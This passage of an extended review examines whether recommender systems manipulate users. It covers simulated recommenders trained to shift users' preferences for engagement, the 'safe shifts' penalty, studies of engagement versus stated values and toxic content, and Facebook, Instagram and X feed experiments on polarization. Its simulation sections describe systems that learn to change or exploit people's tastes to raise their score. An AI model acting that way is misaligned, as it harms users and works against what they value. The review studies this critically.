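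Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the idea to deliberate abuse by training simulated recommenders with rewards for polarizing or depolarizing users. He states that his thesis does not prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current methods could achieve it.

### Safe shifts and welcome changes

If a recommender can gain by changing people, its designers need some way to tell which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that designers list "safe shifts", changes they have reason to trust, and penalize a system for moving users away from them. Their two candidates are no change from the user's initial preferences and the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations. They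 call the second a natural preference shift and treat it as an approximation to having no recommender.

The experiment used simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. The users start near one point, but their choices are less random in two other regions, so a system gets more engagement by moving them there. The users also shift their preferences towards what they expect the feed to offer. The table gives each system's total engagement, followed by the value of the same choices according to the two safe standards.

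| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, and it did so by making users choose things they would not have valued before. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely corrected the problem but cut the system's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the plain myopic system. A company that sells advertising might not accept that loss voluntarily.

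The method uses a model trained only on what users saw and chose. This model can predict how their tastes would change under a new recommender, provided the designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Recommenders trained on those predictions did nearly as well as recommenders trained on the simulated users. A platform could therefore try the method on its own records before launching a new feed.

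Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The recommenders in their experiment interacted only with simulated users, but a notice from CITRIS, a University of California research institute to which two of the authors belong, announced that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

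In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to the idea of natural shifts. Some people are glad that a feed changed them, and a rule against any departure from random recommendations would penalize those changes along with manipulation. They argue that a recommender also needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them.

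People also care how a change comes about. Most welcome a new taste they set out to acquire but resent one that somebody else engineered. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing material likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, since a system might learn to change users' meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) instead. Asking for consent also requires predicting what the material will do to the user, which is the hardest part of the problem.

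Carroll and Russell accepted much of this criticism in later work. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve, including the initial self, the final self, and the self that would have developed naturally. Every option either rewards some undesirable influence or forbids nearly everything. For example, an assistant that serves the initial self could push a man named Bob into becoming a poet because he wants that now, even though he would hate the life once he had it. The most cautious option allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means the system can do nothing.

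These disagreements matter when someone calls a measured change in taste a harm, because click data may look the same for a person who has come to love opera and one who has come to love conspiracy videos.

### Whether the gain is large enough

After reading *Human Compatible*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff objected to Russell's claim. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but he doubted that existing ones did, because making people more predictable is hard. He expected any gain from doing so to be lost in the noise and to be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

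The two-state example illustrates the second half of the objection, that better prediction of present tastes reduces the reward for changing them. Suppose better prediction raises the click rate of the recommender's best ordinary item from 50% to 60%. Showing the hook then loses 0.3 expected clicks at first and gains fewer afterwards. If the hook has a one-in-ten chance of success, a single use needs more than eleven steps to produce a net gain in clicks, up from six.

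Noise is a weaker defence on a large platform. At seven steps the hook's advantage is 0.04 clicks per user, too small to detect in one person. But with about 10,000 users in each of two groups, the expected difference would be twice its standard error, and platforms run tests on far more people. It is harder to work out which of hundreds of earlier recommendations caused a later click. Engineers at Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, describe this problem in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). They say evidence about whether users return is sparse and delayed, and only part of it can be traced to particular recommendations.

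Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing someone's preferences from giving them information. If a feed introduces a viewer to a channel and they then watch twenty of its videos, the recommender benefits in the long run, but the viewer's tastes may not have changed.

Long-horizon systems can also gain by changing which users stay. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose tastes never change and who leave after the first item they dislike. One category of item pleases the two types 79% and 81% of the time, while another pleases one type 95% of the time and the other only 10%. A myopic system chooses the first category and satisfies each user about 4.0 times on average before they leave. A forward-looking system chooses the second and raises that average to 9.55, almost all of it from the half of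 the audience that likes the category, since the other half leaves almost at once. To someone who saw only the clicks, the audience would seem to have developed a strong new taste.

Users can also resist being changed. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. In its simulations, users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions close to what the platform recommended, and the platform earned the most from them. Users who cut back kept opinions close to their original ones. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, adds the influence of friends and derives conditions under which users are better off holding back, even though they consume less. Neither model estimates how many real users notice the drift.

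Freitas-Groff's objection is persuasive for systems trained only on the next response, which include the best-documented feed. It is weaker for systems that optimize over a long horizon and for repeated testing at scale, where small effects on users' later behaviour can influence which versions are kept.

### Harm without a learned strategy

A feed can also change or harm people without gaining anything from the change. If the hook were an extreme video that users clicked on 60% of the time, a myopic system would show it immediately, whether or not it changed anyone's views. So a feed full of extreme material isn't enough to establish Russell's mechanism.

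*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) shows that a recommender can harm users without changing their preferences. Its simulated recommender chooses one video a day from 1,000, always picking the one the user is most likely to finish. Each user has fixed preferences and fixed weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system given information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, while one that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish about 46%. The first system left users about 2.4 points per video worse off than other uses of their time would have, and the second left them about 3 points better off.

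The points are arbitrary, and whether the first result is a loss or a gain depends on the assumed value of people's other activities. But the argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because a system that knows people's weaknesses can already exploit them without changing anyone.

### What live platforms have shown

The demonstrations of learned manipulation described so far were all in simulations. The evidence from live platforms is different, and the most relevant comes from 2026.

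Pinterest has deployed long-horizon rewards in its main feed, search, related images and notifications. Wang and colleagues describe a reward for recommendations that lead users down what the company calls a "rabbit hole" of related images, and another for recommendations that get users to engage with subjects outside their established interests. In A/B tests of the main feed, the rabbit-hole reward raised the number of sessions with meaningful activity by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%. The other reward increased the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

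Pinterest therefore rewards its system, in a small way, for broadening what people engage with. The tests didn't measure whether the system changed people's preferences or merely found interests they already had. The engineers also say they chose the weights to keep immediate engagement steady while increasing return visits. This discourages the sacrifice of immediate engagement that the hook requires, at least on average, though the system could still trade one user's clicks now for another's later.

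Another experiment shows more directly that one recommendation can have lasting effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted video, between 1 and 5 a.m., and only about 18% of the group saw a reminder. Compared with a randomly assigned control group, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app during those hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

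The researchers attribute this to discovery. They argue that the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity material for it to detect that they liked it, and that their reactions to the reminders corrected this. As evidence, they report that after the campaign the treatment group's feeds shifted towards related subjects, such as games and anime, and away from others, such as books and cars. If the cause had been persuasion or novelty, the effect would probably have faded faster and not changed the rest of the feed.

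This case resembles the two-state example, except that the main change may have been in the recommender's information rather than in the user. The platform's ordinary ranking had also missed the profitable step, which people running a public-interest campaign took by accident. A system that was good at finding what would raise engagement weeks later should have found that step without them. This supports Freitas-Groff's doubts, at least for this platform in 2022.

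The evidence for pure discovery isn't conclusive. Users also watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, and either better matching or a growing appetite for the app would produce this result. The researchers acknowledge that the effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. Someone would need to repeat the experiment on another platform before treating the effect's size as typical.

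Even in theory, it is hard to distinguish people discovering their tastes from their tastes changing. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn what they like from what they have consumed, and finds that more experience doesn't always teach them more. What they learn depends on which things they experienced together. For instance, someone who has seen an actor only in comedies can't tell whether they like the actor or the comedies. A platform that controls the combinations can therefore influence what people conclude about their tastes without changing them.

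Neither live study found a recommender that had learned to change people's tastes because this raised its score, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A platform could run a better test by randomly giving some users a myopic ranker and others a long-horizon one, asking both groups about their interests and views, and then moving everyone to the same feed to see whether any difference lasted. Pinterest has already run the first part of this test, but it recorded only what people did in the app.

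## Engagement compared with what users value

The argument's second premise, that engagement differs from what is good for users and for society, is the least disputed. But recommenders would still be poor evidence about AI if the difference were trivial, or if engagement were the best available guide to what people want.

### What people click, say and endorse

A revealed preference is what someone's behaviour suggests they want. A ranking formula that rewards clicks and viewing time relies on revealed preferences. A stated preference is what the person says they want, for instance in a survey about a post. A considered preference is what they would endorse after thinking it over. All three can differ. A man may stop for every video of a street fight, tell a survey that he wants cooking videos, and decide after a month of watching those that he would rather spend his evenings cooking.

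Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so researchers usually ask people what they want and treat the answers as an approximation. Economists tend to distrust such answers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) explains that the answers may not predict behaviour and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. At a workshop, experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies nevertheless train models to predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and include the predictions in their rankings. But users answer surveys far less often than they click, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

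### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that clicks can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have eaten them while wishing someone would move the bowl.

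Kleinberg and his co-authors model each user as two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead and wants a session of limited length. "System 1" acts on impulse, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one. System 2 can end the session only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

A session then has two phases. In the first, each item gives the user an average value v and costs W, which is what the time would have been worth elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase system 2 has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but each item has a probability p of drawing system 1 on to another. These extra items number p/(1 − p) on average, and each still costs W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness"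 of the content. Adding the phases together gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Extra items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
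| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is five-sixths, but the user's benefit is then exactly zero. If p is any higher, the user expects to be worse off for visiting and stops altogether, much as some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

A company could also get 14-item sessions by making the content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93 and p at zero. The user's benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that recorded only session length would give the same result in both cases.

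Moreish items can also be valuable. Suppose each item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit now peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. But it again falls to zero in the longest sessions, which last nearly 19 items.

The model only partly supports the argument from recommenders. Its users know what a visit is worth on average and stay away if visiting would leave them worse off, so optimizing for engagement can eliminate a platform's benefit to them but can't make them worse off than they would be without it. Real people may misjudge what a visit is worth, which is why evidence on self-control and overuse matters. The model also doesn't show how strongly a real feed tempts people to keep scrolling.

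### What users say about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

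Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread that researchers use as a common unit for effect sizes. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD).

Both differences in ratings are small, and the first favours the algorithm. These people valued the feed ranked by engagement about as much as a chronological one, although users had spent longer on the ranked version in Twitter's own experiments. The extra time is therefore weak evidence that users were getting more of what they wanted.

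Milli and her co-authors assembled a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so ranking by stated preference could make a feed more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling.

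A smaller study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), had a similar result. Most participants were more satisfied with feeds they had curated themselves than with one built to maximize engagement. One participant described the engagement-maximizing feed as "more about shock value and entertainment".

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) started from people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, they used a psychological theory that lists 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scored how strongly each post in participants' own X feeds expressed each value. In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared the top 20 posts in X's order with the top 20 ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly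 identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value.

The researchers reordered 188 feeds by the values users had chosen, and the average agreement with X's order was 0.06 on Kendall's tau. On this scale, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. X's ranking was therefore almost unrelated to how well posts fitted those values, but this doesn't show that the feed worked against them. The experiment also tested whether people could recognize a value-ranked feed, which is different from wanting to use one, since someone who cares deeply about equality may still use X to follow football.

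Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X's algorithm tended to amplify values that conflicted with users' own. They studied which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted to 715 American users in autumn 2024. The values in the posts available from those accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

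Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to those values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and a formula that weights replies heavily then shows them more such posts. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms mistake both agreement and anger for a desire to see more.

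This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Epstein also told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers, which is close to what Milli and colleagues observed in their third feed.

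### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when provocative material disappears, which an audit can't reveal. The study covered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and its 742 participants installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. Text counted as toxic if at least three in ten readers would be likely to call it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen.

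Engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 SD on an index of time spent, posts viewed, reactions and similar measures. Participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer adverts there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A company that removed toxic posts could therefore lose revenue to competitors that kept them. Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

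The same researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 participants to find out whether people were better off without the toxic posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked the hateful post. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A click on a toxic post can therefore come from curiosity about something unpleasant or from enjoyment.

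Toxicity may not raise engagement everywhere. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials covering 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filters changed what people saw but not their behaviour. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, found that feeds can be made less polarizing without reducing engagement.

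A later experiment suggests that toxic posts are not simply bad for the people who see them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. People in the group with toxic posts hidden also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own political side. The researchers think the filter cut people off from what those around them were arguing about.

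If this result holds up, engagement was a better guide to these users' mental health than the common-sense view that a cleaner feed is better for them. But the result covers only the people reading the posts. The researchers also cite evidence linking online hate speech to violence against minorities, so a post can be good for its readers and still harm other people. Neither engagement nor a perfect record of what each user wanted would measure that harm.

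### Facebook's new measure in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook tried to switch to a better proxy for what users value. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family, over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal described the effects of Facebook's new formula, using internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The formula gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and thirty for a substantial comment, adjusted for how close the people were. But people write long comments out of anger as well as affection. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more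 people.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any formula and that it employed a team to limit the damage.

The company's reply is partly fair, because staff warnings and complaints from parties are not a controlled comparison, and much else happened in politics after 2018. But Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction did not distinguish warm conversations from fights, so it could reward anger even though the company had not set out to do so. Independent evidence indicates that such a measure would favour hostility. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents was a much stronger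 predictor of sharing than emotional language.

X has had the same problem with replies. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to Epstein's study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. According to 404 Media, he said that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The weights X published that August rise from 5 to 20 for such posts, so X may have added 15 to the weight instead of multiplying it by 15. Bier gave no data for the improvement. If he is right, the gap between engagement and users' wishes was real, but engineers could close much of it by adjusting one weight. His remedy also resembles Facebook's in 2018, which is a reason to wait for evidence that it worked.

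### Whether anyone can measure the gap

The Netflix engineer who asked what it would mean to measure a recommender's alignment had practical reasons for doubt. People say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality crime shows. Few customers rate what they watch, and tools for customizing recommendations often fail because few people use them. He also asked whether, if recommendations based on stated wishes led more people to cancel, that would mean their true preference was not to have Netflix.

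In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each kind of answer, then gave 6,488 new participants recommendations from one of the two or at random. Both recommenders beat random choice on every measure.

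The two recommenders chose different articles for 2,504 people. Among them, 52% of those who received the "actual" recommendation chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who received the "ideal" one. Readers also enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the "ideal" articles scored higher for making people feel better off (3.91 against 3.20) and for time well spent (4.26 against 3.87). People also said they would pay more for the "ideal" service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

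Researchers can measure a form of misalignment by asking people afterwards whether the recommendation did them any good, but the measure has flaws. Someone may say that an article on personal finance left them better off because that sounds like the right answer, and people who say they would use a service again may not do so. The experiment also involved only one recommendation per person, and people might tire of worthy articles if they received them every day. Even so, the experiment used a more demanding standard than whether recommendations are better than random, which is a very low one.

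The engineer's argument about money is harder to dismiss. Advertising-funded platforms gain from longer use, but he said Netflix's incentive is to win subscriptions, not to increase viewing. He argued that if people pay for what they want, Netflix should have an incentive to provide it.

The two-system model partly supports his view. In the example above, a service that earns money from every item earns the most from 15-item sessions, which give the user no benefit. If the service instead carried no adverts and charged a fee worth 3 units of benefit per session, users would cancel once their benefit fell below 3. The company therefore couldn't let p rise above two-thirds, and it would earn nothing from the extra items anyway.

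But a subscription service still has to choose what to recommend, and if it uses viewing time to predict who will renew, it relies on the same proxy as other services. Renewal doesn't always show that users value a service either, because some people keep paying for services they no longer want. Since 2022, Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with adverts, which gives it a reason to want more viewing time.

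## Feed experiments on political attitudes and polarization

The gap between engagement and what people value matters more if feeds change their users' views. The third premise of the argument from recommenders is that they change what people do and believe on a large scale, and Russell's boldest claims of this kind are about politics. Researchers have tested the premise by changing some users' feeds, leaving others alone, and comparing the two groups' survey answers days or months later.

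"Polarization" means several things in this research, and a feed could affect one without affecting the others. Issue opinions are views on particular questions, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. Party identity is whether someone identifies as a Democrat, a Republican or neither. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, which researchers often measure with ratings from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). For example, a voter can take a harder line on immigration without changing party or disliking the other side more.

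### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments came from a joint project between Meta and academics during the 2020 US presidential election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) states that Meta could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to assess the collaboration, thought Meta had still set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but also called the studies rigorous and transparent.

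In one experiment, a team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Users who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, so removing the ranking cut time spent by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. The change of feed did not significantly affect issue polarization (how far apart people's opinions on issues are), affective polarization or political knowledge.

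These changes could have offset each other. If untrustworthy political posts and incivility both make people more hostile, a feed with more of one and less of the other might leave their hostility unchanged. The experiment tested all the changes together, which is the right way to evaluate a proposal to bring back chronological feeds but a poor way to measure the effect of any single change.

The same team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds in a sample of 23,000 people (Princeton University, 2023). This cut political news in those feeds by more than half and untrustworthy content by 31%. Polarization again stayed the same. These users also learned less about the news, which Guess explained by noting that reshares include even more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

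*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber theory that people grow more partisan because they mostly hear from their own side. Facebook's data partly fitted the theory. The median US user got about half of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and only 15% from sources on the other side. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and only one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

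The experiment covered 23,377 people and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For roughly half of them, the researchers moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed, which cut the share of such posts from 54% to 36%. Posts from sources that leaned neither way replaced more of them than posts from opposing sources did. People in this group engaged less with like-minded posts overall, but were more likely to engage with each one they saw.

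The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight political outcomes they measured, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and positions on issues, but not party identity. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was 0.056 SD, in the direction opposite to what the theory predicts, since people who saw less from their own side became slightly more consistent in their votes and views of candidates. It was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also found no significant effect in any of their 272 subgroup comparisons.

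Another part of the project studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political adverts from the feeds of some of them for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the experiment had not compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's published paper didn't report these changes.

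Guess and his co-authors found that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to calculate that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may have come from temporary measures, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

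The original paper included the caveat that its results might have been different if the researchers had compared the existing ranking with some other system. Bagchi and colleagues don't think this answers the objection, because the existing ranking changed partway through the experiment.

Their figures imply a smaller effect than the original result, but in the same direction. Even if the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The true figure could be higher, since the measures covered only part of the period. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

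The consequences for polarization are harder to estimate. People in the chronological group were leaving a feed on which Meta had taken unusual precautions. If the ordinary feed is more polarizing than that one, the experiment underestimated the effect of leaving the ordinary feed. The like-minded experiment ran on the same dates, but both of its groups kept a ranked feed, so the emergency measures probably affected both.

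The dispute also shows how little control outside researchers have over an experiment on someone else's platform. The dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, and a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its algorithm to look better.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the 2020 experiments had been using ranked feeds for years, so the chronological experiment could show the effects of leaving a ranked feed but not of first starting to use one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

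The researchers worked without X's help in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could assign people to a feed at random and pay them $2.50 to keep to it and return for a second survey. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed that survey, and 85% of them said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

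Switching on the ranked feed changed people's opinions on issues. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21), on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

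Switching the algorithm on or off had almost no effect on party identity or affective polarization. An index combining the two changed by −0.004 SD when the researchers switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 SD when they switched it off.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on issue opinions either. A small sample doesn't explain this, since 3,759 people began on the ranked feed, three times as many as began without it. Judging by the published estimates, even a leftward shift of 0.06 SD, half the size of the effect of switching the algorithm on, would fall outside the margin of error.

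The researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share was about a third in both. Ranking changed the sources much more than the political balance. It reduced news organizations' share of posts from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised political activists' share from 21.5% to 27.3%.

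### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The researchers estimate that these participants, had they switched back, would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left the chronological feed. Someone who turns off a ranked feed after years of use still sees posts from the accounts they followed through it.

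If this is right, it could also explain the 2020 results, since Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed kept their existing friends, pages and groups. The answers about Trump support the explanation only weakly. The share who considered the investigations unacceptable was 25.2% among people newly switched to X's ranked feed and 19.6% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. It was 23.4% among those who had used the ranked feed throughout, closer to the newly switched group, and 22.4% among those who had just left it, halfway between the first two figures.

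But people who choose different feeds may have had different politics to begin with. The ranked tab was X's default, so anyone on the chronological one had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more often white and better educated than other users, and they used X more for serious news. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics. They couldn't adjust for personality, and acknowledge that people who like to control what they see might react differently to an algorithm.

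The researchers randomly assigned participants' feeds but not the accounts they followed, so following conservative activists may have changed people's opinions, or people whose opinions had already shifted may have sought out those accounts. Data on follows came from only 2,387 participants, about 550 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

Having people leave a platform is one way to test the explanation, because it removes the accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. A larger experiment in 2020 gives the explanation less support. Some of its 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, and the effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero.

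The rightward shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm probably pushed Republicans and Democrats further apart on issues without making them like each other any less.

This is the best evidence that a deployed feed has changed political opinions, but it doesn't show that the pursuit of engagement caused the change. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, in this case Musk. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he bought the company, so he is a less likely explanation for the tilt. Switching the algorithm on also raised engagement by 0.14 SD, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it did so by making people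 more conservative. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so nobody knows whether the effect would be the same today.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

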